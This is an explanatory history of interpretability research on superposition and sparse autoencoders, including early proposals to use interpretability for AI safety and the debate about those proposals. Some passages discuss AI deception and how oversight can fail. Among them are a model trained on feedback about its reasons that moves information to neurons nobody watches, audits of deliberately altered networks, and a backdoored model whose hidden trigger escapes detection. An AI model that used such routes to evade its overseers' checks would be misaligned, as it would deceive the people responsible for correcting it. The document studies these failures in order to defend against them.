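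Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some of the neurons shared between features functioned. For example, a neuron might read feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and write to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an erroneous 4 to B's. When B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and an erroneous ¼ to A's. Almost all the error is therefore in B's output. A second neuron strongly lowers B's output whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero, so the remaining error usually does no harm.

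The absolute value experiment is good evidence that training can find ways of computing with shared neurons, but it doesn't measure how much a network gains from doing so. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that comparing losses across levels of sparsity would not measure this gain, because changing the sparsity also changes the task. The paper also leaves open whether absolute value is typical of the functions that real networks compute.

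### What they expected to carry over

The basic results about toy models were solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of them from a draft, and their comments appeared with the paper. However, the Redwood researchers found that the map of when features share dimensions looked quite different with other activation functions, so its exact boundaries are specific to this set-up.

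Elhage and colleagues presented much of the rest as exploratory. They described the regular shapes as almost "too elegant to be true" and probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model. They said they were far from a full theory of features with unequal importance or correlations. They looked only briefly at training, during which features jumped from one arrangement to another as the loss dropped suddenly. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but guessed that superposition itself and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would carry over, perhaps along with a link to adversarial attacks. They were much less sure about the geometry and the training jumps.

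The researchers argued that real networks resembled the toy model because it fitted known observations. Polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layers as neurons that respond to a single feature. InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, where features are more specific and presumably rarer. The first layer of neurons in a language model is extremely polysemantic, and it probably handles very rare features, such as those that distinguish the German word "die" from the English one. These observations support the theory only weakly, because the researchers knew them before they built the toy model and because accidental overlap or a rotated layer could produce some of the same mixing.

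The researchers wanted to confirm superposition in a real network because they believed that listing a model's features would help in making claims about its safety.

### Overlap in the output layer of language models

Testing the toy model's predictions on real models requires a substitute for the missing list of features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used tokens, the words and word pieces a language model reads and writes. A model's last step compares its activations with one stored direction per token, and there are more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions.

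They began with a version of the toy model in which some features occurred more often than others. By adjusting the training procedure, they could make the network either drop the rare features or store every feature with overlap. When it dropped the rare features, the way the loss fell as the network grew depended on how common the features were. When it stored every feature, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of frequencies, so doubling the dimensions halved the loss. This happens because the average squared overlap between many directions packed into *m* dimensions is about 1/*m*.

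Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The models stored directions for far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. After subtracting a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they found that the rest fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a power of 1 in the toy model.

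This is strong evidence of superposition at the output, because a network without it could not have represented most of its vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the models arrange their directions as the toy does. Random directions in *m* dimensions also have squared overlaps that average 1/*m*, so that pattern alone doesn't distinguish careful packing from chance. The analysis covers only tokens, which the researchers can list because engineers chose them, and not concepts such as "legal text" or "deception", which are represented in the middle layers. A model's loss also depends on its depth, which tends to grow with its width.

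### Counting features in the middle layers

To study the middle layers, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders as a measuring instrument. They work out each learned feature's share *pᵢ* of the total activation and compute

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If 100 learned features have equal shares, F is 100, while features that are rarely or weakly active add little. Dividing F by the number of neurons measures superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more features than it could store without interference. The researchers checked the method on 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, where they could read the correct value from the weights. The estimates from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct values.

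In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, one early block of neurons had the highest count of effective features. The paper gives two values for that count, 5,600 and 10,000, and the larger is about 20 per neuron. Neither is reliable as an absolute number, because the count depends on the autoencoder's size and settings. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. It is also somewhat circular to use a method that assumes an oversized dictionary to show that a model needs one.

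Networks that sort or reverse short sequences provided a more convincing test. Features in these tasks are active on nearly every input, so the toy model predicts that they should not share dimensions. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the measure rose to about 1, which indicates no superposition, and stopped there. Reducing the dimensions further made the networks fail. The same measure indicates heavy superposition in a language model, so this result is hard to explain if the measure finds superposition everywhere.

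### Christmas, December and the Beatles

The regular shapes have matched real language models less well. Researchers have found related features clustered together and the months of the year arranged in a circle, rather than the small, separate pentagons and pairs that the original toy would suggest. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, attribute the difference to the toy's independent features. They kept the toy network but replaced its made-up data with records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. These word features are known exactly, and they occur together in realistic ways.

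Interference between such features can be helpful. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, an active "December" adds to the signal for "Christmas" when that word is probably present too. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. Months close in the calendar also occur together more often, so their directions form a circle. A network can rely heavily on this interference. It barely recovers "Beatles" from that word's input alone, but in 81% of the passages that contain the word, the surrounding words improve the reconstruction. The ReLU still suppresses false signals for "Beatles" in similar passages that don't mention the band.

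This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Storing *d* features the way the original toy model did takes a total squared weight of about *d*, but exploiting the correlations can reduce this to about *m*. Engineers commonly train language models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Prieto and colleagues found that it made the clusters stronger. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, whose features were independent, weight decay made the network drop features instead.

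Elhage and colleagues had seen part of this in 2022, when correlated features ended up side by side, but they still treated interference mainly as noise. If interference also carries information, overlapping directions may reflect a real relationship between concepts, and a method that separates them completely could discard something the model uses. The word experiment used a toy model, so it shows only that correlations are enough to produce such clusters and circles, which may also have other causes in language models.

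### Does superposition make networks easier to fool?

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, chosen to make a network fail. Superposition may explain why such changes work. If the output for one feature also responds slightly to a hundred others, an attacker can change all hundred slightly so that the effects add up. In the toy model, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues called this preliminary and hesitated to extend it to practice. If the explanation is right, training a network on adversarial examples should reduce its superposition.

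Later tests on image classifiers gave conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report the expected connection in toy models and in ResNet-18, a standard image network. Bereska and colleagues found that the direction of the connection depended on the task. Their estimate of the number of features fell by up to 60% when networks had to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled with two classes. Wider networks tended to gain features, and in their ResNet-18 the early layers lost features while the deeper ones gained many. Superposition may well contribute to adversarial vulnerability, but more superposition doesn't always mean more vulnerability.

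### Computing with too few neurons

The evidence is weakest on whether real networks compute in superposition, as opposed to storing features that way. The question has been difficult even in toy models. In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces the network's success to noise in the training targets, which mixed the features together. Without the noise, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

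*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalizes large errors much more heavily and so discourages the network from ignoring half the functions. With this loss, each feature received its own code, a particular set of neurons. When the researchers substituted codes they had designed by hand, the loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network, so they seem to have understood the mechanism. They count almost no earlier toy models in which training, rather than design, produced computation in superposition, a stricter standard than Elhage and colleagues had applied to their absolute-value network.

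Counting neurons can't settle the matter for larger models because, as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out, several mechanisms are consistent with a layer much narrower than its number of features. Tests that disturb a model's activations may reveal more. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found signs from such tests that language models correct errors feature by feature, roughly as the toy model's ReLU corrects small false signals.

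Overlap between features creates false connections in a network's weights as well as false signals in its activations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these false connections as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole, rather than on one example at a time. Even someone with a complete list of features would have to work out which connections between them do anything useful.

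## Safety uses written down before the tool existed, 2018–2022

The idea that interpretability could make AI safer is older than the toy model. According to Hase and Shen, interpretability was a bullet point in a 2016 paper on safety problems, and by 2020 entire research directions were devoted to it. Some proposals from these years describe specific uses in enough detail to compare with later work.

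### Feedback on a model's reasons

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) presents visual displays for InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. One display shows which detectors, such as one for floppy ears, led the network to label a photograph a Labrador retriever. Near the end, the article proposes using such displays in training.

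Developers can train a model on human feedback about its behaviour, but this fails if a fault doesn't show up in the behaviour people see. A model may discriminate without any single decision looking wrong, or it may make decisions in a way that has bad consequences only in situations missing from its training. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggested that people also give feedback on how the model reached its decision, so that it would learn to make the right decisions "for the right reasons". This was technically feasible because a program can calculate how each weight affects a display of the model's decision process, and then adjust the weights to fit the feedback.

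Suppose a model that screens job applicants has a neuron that detects their sex. The trainer could add a penalty to the loss whenever that neuron is active. Training can then reduce the penalty by making the model ignore sex, or by moving the information to neurons the trainer isn't watching. The display looks the same in both cases. The article warns in parentheses that such training "may lead to the model fooling us". This is a serious weakness, because once developers use the display in training, it no longer provides an independent check on the result.

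The article also proposed comparing the internals of models, for instance during training or after transfer to a new task. This is an early description of model diffing. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues expected that matching neurons between two networks would be hard.

The article came close to dictionary learning when it used matrix factorization to simplify its displays. The method groups a layer's hundreds of neurons into a few patterns that roughly reproduce the layer's activations on one photograph. It gives fewer patterns than neurons and a new set for each photograph, whereas a dictionary for superposition needs more directions than neurons and has to work for every input. The article mentions other researchers' work on directions that keep their meaning across images, and suggests that these could help in comparing models. For neurons that respond to both cats and cars, it suggests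 showing several pictures or rotating the directions, though rotation can't undo superposition.

### A second chance before deployment

The fullest early account of the safety uses is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger's write-up of his conversations with Olah. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a human can.) Olah led the interpretability team at OpenAI that published *Zoom In* four months later. Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation of what Olah believed. He described four uses, in Olah's order of importance.

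The first use was auditing. Developers would examine what a system had learned before deploying it, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the system and try again. Hubinger called this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. He expected it to help as long as the system was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example to make it classify images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher, given only the altered network, must use interpretability tools to work out what changed without looking at the images it gets wrong. This restriction makes the game better practice for safety work, because a dangerous system may make no visible mistakes until it is in use.

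An auditor might start at the network's "rifle" output and check which neurons feed into it. Strong positive weights from a dog detector and a cat detector would reveal the change. A strong weight from a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would be ambiguous, so polysemantic neurons were a practical problem for auditing as well as a scientific puzzle.

The game has a known right answer, so players can tell a correct diagnosis from one that is only plausible. It is easier than a real audit in one important way, because the altered network does nothing to hide its behavior. Hubinger reported no results. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, asked how well the auditors had done. Researchers have since played versions of the game with language models.

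The second use was deliberate design, in which engineers would improve models by understanding why they work instead of by trial and error. Olah also hoped this would change people's standards. In his analogy, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger bridge, but after seeing a proper structural analysis, they would notice when one was missing.

The third was feedback on a model's reasoning, as in the 2018 article. Hubinger added that the team was working on model diffing, which could let an overseer follow how a model's concepts change during training.

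The fourth use was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with ones that act, so he put most of his hope in the other three uses.

### What Olah said himself

Olah commented under Hubinger's post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He gave much of the credit to a group of researchers around the online journal *Distill*, but said that not all of them would agree with him about safety. The post is therefore good evidence of Olah's views in 2019, but weaker evidence of his colleagues' aims.

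In a 2021 podcast interview, after leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, Olah used the same golfing term. Hubinger had ranked auditing first, but Olah described it as a fallback. Ideally, people would understand a powerful AI system completely. If that proved impossible, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative at that moment. If that failed too, they might still catch some of the problems and get another try. The two rankings are compatible because a modest goal can be the most important if it is the most likely to succeed.

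Olah also said in the interview that testing wasn't enough, because developers can test for problems they anticipate, but he was worried about "unknown unknowns", problems nobody had thought of. To catch those, researchers would need to understand far more of a model than they did. The largest circuit they had studied carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

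According to Hubinger, Olah believed that people willing to inspect every neuron could translate a network into something like readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. Gabriel Goh, a member of the team, wrote in the comments that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. Filan doubted that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would scale to large models. Superposition is a further difficulty, because inspecting every neuron would not produce a list of the features.

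### Why safety seemed to need a list of features

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and that superposition made this difficult. Tests can't establish such a claim, because they cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Showing that none of the model's features contributes to deception in a certain way might establish it, but researchers would need a list of every feature. They could use the list of neurons if the network had no superposition and its features lined up with its neurons, but superposition rules this out.

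If the features don't line up with neurons but there is no superposition, researchers could still build the list step by step. They would find one feature, remove its direction from the activations and search what is left for the next one. With superposition, this goes wrong even if the first feature is correct. In the earlier two-neuron example, French text had the direction (0.8, 0.6), cooking had (−0.6, 0.8) and legal text had (0, 1). Removing the French direction leaves cooking unchanged, but it turns legal text into

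(0, 1) − 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.48, 0.64) = 0.8 × (−0.6, 0.8).

This is the cooking direction at 0.8 strength, so contracts and recipes are no longer distinguishable.

Superposition can also cause errors in simpler checks. Researchers might look for manipulation by measuring how similar a model's activations are to those on known examples of deception. Interference from a harmless feature could then make harmless text look suspicious.

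Conversely, someone who knows all the feature directions can use compressed sensing to describe the layer as if it were a larger one with a neuron for each feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore used "solving superposition" to mean any method that allows someone to list the features. They described three approaches: training models without superposition, finding the directions after training by dictionary learning, and combining the two.

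### What a complete list would prove

The weakest step in the argument is from features to behaviour. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that showing a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature "isn't quite what we want". They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model needs some concept of deception to summarise a fraud trial or explain the plot of *Othello*, so finding the feature is weak evidence that the model deceives anyone.

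They hoped to make subtler claims instead, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Such claims are closer to what a safety argument needs, but supporting them requires much more than a list of features. Researchers would have to understand the connections between features, though many of those connections may be side effects of superposition, and know which circuits would be dangerous.

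A claim about every feature also fails if the list of features leaves one out. Elhage and colleagues rejected the shortcut of understanding a model only on one narrow kind of input, because safety claims have to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. Dictionary learning has trouble meeting this standard because it learns from a sample of activations. It can't find a feature that is never active in the sample, and the finished list doesn't show that anything is missing, which is a big limitation for catching unknown unknowns.

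Elhage and colleagues called listing features the most promising path they could see, but did not claim it was the only one. Olah's fallback from 2021, checking whether a model is being manipulative right now, would require a reliable way to recognise manipulation but not a complete list of features. It would give no guarantee about the model's future behaviour.

### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticised nearly all of these uses in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post he published in August 2023, less than two months before Bricken and colleagues reported their results with sparse autoencoders. He thought "enumerative safety", the plan to list a model's features and check them for danger, was doomed from the start.

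Segerie's main objection was that no individual feature is dangerous or safe in itself. A model with a feature that responds to guns might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. He compared features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the molecules they form are harmful. Worrying abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness, are made up of many ordinary parts. Situational awareness probably includes knowing the date and what the user needs, and a model without those features would be less useful. A system might even deceive people through the way its parts interact with the world, though no single part looks deceptive.

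This goes further than the footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers could use claims about circuits to deal with the gun example, by checking what the gun feature is connected to. Such claims would not help if the deception depends on something outside the network, such as written instructions that the model looks up and follows.

Segerie also doubted that audits could detect deception, and quoted a later argument by Hubinger. A model that would seize power if it got the chance might not be planning to when auditors examine it, just as a factory cleaning robot might have no plan for what to do in a jungle. There may then be no deceptive thought to find. This is a strong objection to looking for active deception, but a weaker one to the auditing game, where the altered connections are in the network whether or not anything activates them.

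Another objection, which Segerie took from the researcher Charlie Steiner, is that a second try helps only if the developers understand what went wrong. Suppose half of all training runs produce a dangerous model, and an audit passes every safe model but catches four in five of the dangerous ones. If developers retrain until a model passes, they will deploy a dangerous one a sixth of the time, compared with half the time without audits. But if their method produces the same flaw in every run, all the models are dangerous, and the first to pass will be one that the audit missed. The auditing game is useful here because auditors have to diagnose the flaw instead of passing or failing the model.

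Segerie argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a model, he would expect its researchers to have used ordinary prompting.

### The replies

In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with judging new science by its foreseeable uses. He asked readers to imagine Galileo having to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought people in AI safety too often reason backwards from the outcome they want, and should spend more time on research that gives them useful feedback. If he is right, a use shouldn't be discounted because nobody wrote down a plan for it. But his argument supports interpretability research in general and gives no reason to expect that listing features will make a model safe.

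Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, also said he doesn't usually reason backwards from an end use to today's projects. He saw interpretability as a bet on creating tools that other safety methods could use. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, each might be able to criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments.

Others accepted part of the criticism. Abram Demski agreed that enumerative safety, at least in the version Segerie attacked, was a bad idea. He thought much of the rest showed only that existing work was unimpressive, and that researchers could do better. Ryan Greenblatt thought that mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, with researchers able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain it very well. He estimated that fully explaining a trillion-parameter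 model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought the field was very far from this standard, because researchers chose which parts to explain and even then explained them poorly.

In a later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob conceded that a complete account of a model is probably too hard and would take too many resources, but argued that it may also be unnecessary. Engineers can judge whether a bridge is stable without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities. Deception is also a large-scale behaviour. If only a handful of such behaviours are active when a model writes each word, checking every word for deception could take few resources. Vaintrob considered this story plausible, but not more than 50% likely. Checking each word as the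 model writes it would also give up what made the list attractive in 2022, the prospect of showing in advance that the model will never deceive.

Segerie later revised some of his views in a review of his own post. He was surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, because friends of his had tried the idea without success. He was no longer sure that listing features was infeasible, and he thought he had probably been wrong that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. He still saw no clear way to base a safety argument on a list of features. If researchers trained an autoencoder on a model with a hidden trigger, using only text without the trigger, he expected them to find no deception feature. This is the most worrying case of the unsampled feature problem, because a model's developers may not know that the trigger exists.

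His demand that interpretability beat simpler methods is still disputed. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard favours methods that score well on a task over methods that help people understand the model. That is a fair concern about research priorities, but someone choosing a tool to check a model before release still needs to know which one works best.

### Purpose, method and use

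Judged by the three questions for deciding whether a use was planned, the early statements compare as follows.

| Statement | Goal of safer AI | Dictionary learning on activations | Specific uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, March 2018 | Yes | No, though it grouped activations into a few patterns per image | Feedback on a model's reasons; comparing models |
| Hubinger's account of Olah's views, November 2019 | Yes | No | Audits before deployment; model diffing; feedback on a model's reasons |
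| Elhage and colleagues, September 2022 | Yes | Yes, as one of three approaches | Listing all features to support claims about what a model will never do |

Auditing and model diffing had therefore been described as safety uses of interpretability about three years before Elhage and colleagues proposed dictionary learning as a way to list a model's features. The 2019 plan was to audit and diff models with whatever tools the team could develop. Of the three texts, only the 2022 text connects a safety goal to dictionary learning, and the use it describes is listing all of a model's features. None of the three proposes steering a model by changing its features while it runs.

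## How sparse autoencoders were chosen, 2022–2023

Anthropic spent the next year exploring the three approaches that Elhage and colleagues had described: building models without superposition, finding the feature directions after training, and reducing superposition during training so that what remained would be easier to untangle. It settled on finding the directions after training, using a sparse autoencoder.

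A penalty on the activations of the middle layer was enough to remove superposition from the toy models, but it raised their loss. In a language model the increase could be large, because superposition makes room for features that are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues noted, for example, that language models could identify several of them, though their names presumably came up less than once in a million tokens.

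Finding the directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but researchers expected it to require a huge computation. For a large language model, the data would be the activations of millions of neurons on billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand times as many entries as there are neurons. Nobody would know the right number of entries in advance.

For the combined approach, Elhage and colleagues expected that a mild penalty could remove a little superposition with almost no increase in loss. Training settles near the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, and small changes near that minimum barely affect the loss. They also thought a model with no superposition would be useful even if it performed badly, because researchers could read its features directly and use them as the known answer when testing other methods.

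### Making neurons compete

Anthropic had already tried to build a more readable model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, published in June, changed the nonlinear function that a layer of neurons applies. Normally each neuron's activation depends only on its own summed input. With the new function, called SoLU, it also depends on the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

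Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, strongly favouring the largest numbers. Multiplying each number by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0), a strong signal on one neuron, almost unchanged, but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1), a signal spread over four neurons, to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A network therefore loses most of a feature's signal if it spreads the feature over many neurons, which should push training towards one neuron per feature.

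On its own, the function made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance, in models of up to about 50 billion parameters, by adding a layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size.

Three members of the team then examined 60 neurons from each type of model at five sizes, without knowing which type a neuron came from. They had a minute or two per neuron to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found one for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%.

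The normalisation could also undo the effect of SoLU. A feature spread over many neurons comes out of SoLU weak, but normalisation makes it strong again whenever no other feature dominates the layer. One researcher checked this on a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, far more of the neuron's weak activations came from unrelated text. He did not sort the examples blind, so he could have been biased, but the effect was large.

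The increase from 35% to 60% shows that more neurons had a clear main meaning. The neurons' other features may only have become harder to see, and the raters would have missed them because they looked only at the strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about their measure.

### Why a mixed neuron can give a lower loss

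Anthropic also trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explained the result using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token.

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Certainty about the right token costs nothing, an even guess between two tokens costs ln 2, and an even guess among three costs ln 3. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain whenever A is present and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

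¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

The one-neuron example depends on a shortage of neurons, since a model with a neuron for every feature could represent each one separately without performing worse. But that shortage was also the reason to expect superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which concerns models with very few active neurons. Elhage and colleagues had suggested looking at mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each input and so can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. The one-neuron example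 doesn't rule out a design in which neurons take little enough computation for every feature to have its own.

The result also depends on the loss. If the same model were trained to minimise the squared error of its predicted probabilities, the clean neuron and the mixed one would each have a loss of ½. A sparse autoencoder does minimise squared error, so its loss doesn't inherently favour mixing features the way a language model's does.

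### Choosing a weaker algorithm

Classical dictionary learning, such as Olshausen and Field's, runs a new search for every input. Bricken and colleagues tried several methods of this kind and had problems with overfitting. They also wanted to train on billions of examples, which is much easier with a sparse autoencoder.

Their other reason was that the classical methods might be too powerful. A layer of a language model doesn't exactly solve the NP-hard problem of finding the sparsest combination of features, so a thorough search could find features in the activations that the model can't read. A sparse autoencoder does about as much computation as one layer of the model, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

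This argument for caution is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. The model may not use a feature that the autoencoder can detect, and it may use several layers to extract a feature that the autoencoder misses.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of feature strengths, and the decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

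x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The vector b_d is a baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The encoder uses each row of the matrix Wₑ to measure how strongly one learned feature seems to be present. The bias bₑ adjusts the threshold for each feature, and the ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. Each column of the dictionary, W_d, is the direction of one learned feature, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to the features' strengths.

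Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over the activation vectors. As in Olshausen and Field's formula, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second charges for activity, with λ setting the balance between them. The directions in W_d must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the charge by making every direction twice as long and every strength half as large.

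Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an autoencoder has learned three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are a third of a turn apart. The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 2λ.

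If the first two features are both active at strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73). The encoder computes 1, 1 and −2, so it identifies the right features but gives each only half its true strength, because the two interfere. A full search would have found the correct strengths. The simpler algorithm is less accurate, though two features usually interfere much less in a layer with hundreds of neurons.

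The penalty on activity causes another error, called shrinkage. Suppose one feature is active at strength 2 and λ is 1. If the autoencoder estimates the strength as f, its loss is (2 − f)² + f. This loss is lowest at f = 1.5, where it is 1.75, compared with 2 at the correct strength, so training leads the autoencoder to underestimate.

### Recovering features that researchers had chosen

Anthropic was exploring sparse autoencoders alongside other approaches. Bricken and colleagues credit a team at the AI safety company Conjecture with leading Anthropic to concentrate on them. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) began with artificial data made from known parts, as Olshausen and Field had.

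The researchers chose random feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added a few together at a time to make artificial activation vectors. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and let some tend to occur together. After training an autoencoder on these vectors, they found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged the similarities.

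To the researchers' "slight surprise", the autoencoder recovered the true directions. This wasn't guaranteed, because the loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions, and other directions might have provided those equally well. The result held over an almost tenfold range of λ. It also held for dictionaries with up to eight times as many entries as there were true features, which was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real model has.

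The researchers then applied the method to a small language model with six layers. They had no list of its features, so they looked for signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. One sign was "dead" entries, which never activate and had appeared when a dictionary had more entries than it needed. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries that agree are probably both close to the truth, because there is only one correct answer and incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways.

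Neither sign appeared. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead entries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. One possible explanation was that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues called the evidence for this very weak, and Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many readers took it too seriously.

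If the number was anywhere near right, analysing a large model could cost more than training it. That would be a serious problem for safety, because the team wanted to examine models frequently during training. The team had the best evidence for sparse autoencoders, but in December 2022 it wrote that building models without superposition was looking increasingly attractive. Anthropic would later give up that approach.

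In April 2023 the Conjecture researchers reported a second attempt, on a tiny model with 64 neurons per layer. This time the results looked much more like those from the artificial data. They suspected that they had not trained their earlier autoencoders enough. They tentatively estimated that one layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of which were easy to label. One of these responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". By June other researchers had reproduced the experiments with artificial data and, unlike Conjecture, published their code.

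### Testing the method on Pythia

Some of the people who reproduced the results then worked with Sharkey on a larger study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023). They studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mostly analysed the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so there is little reason to expect its individual dimensions to mean anything.

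Researchers training sparse autoencoders needed a way to score thousands of learned features, so they used a method OpenAI had developed for neurons. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. The model then predicts, from that description alone, how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

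Among the first five features in one dictionary, the highest score was 0.57, for a feature that responded to the number 5 but also weakly to personal names, so it was not entirely monosemantic. GPT-4 described another feature as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and that description scored 0.55. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a vague description about actions scored −0.11.

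In the early layers, the learned features scored much higher on average than individual dimensions, random directions, or directions found by principal components analysis or independent component analysis. But by layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder was barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder or the scoring was failing there. The scoring ignored features' effects on the output, which are often the easiest way to explain features in late layers.

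The researchers also tested whether the features affect what the model does. In one kind of test sentence, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, whom the model should predict is "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the strength of each learned feature. Then they reran the original sentence with a few features set to their values from the Vanessa version, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that version.

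Using the learned features, the researchers could bring the model's predictions equally close to the target with fewer and smaller changes than when they used principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so even changing many features left the predictions further from the target. Because the experiment changed the model's activations and observed the results, it is better evidence that the model uses the features than a plausible description of them is, though it covered only one simple task.

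### 512 neurons and up to 131,072 learned features

Anthropic's work on dictionary learning began with small networks that classify handwritten digits, according to a research update on its Transformer Circuits Thread. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported results from their one-layer language model, where the effect of each feature on the output is easy to calculate. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the model's 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They found that more training data made the features sharper.

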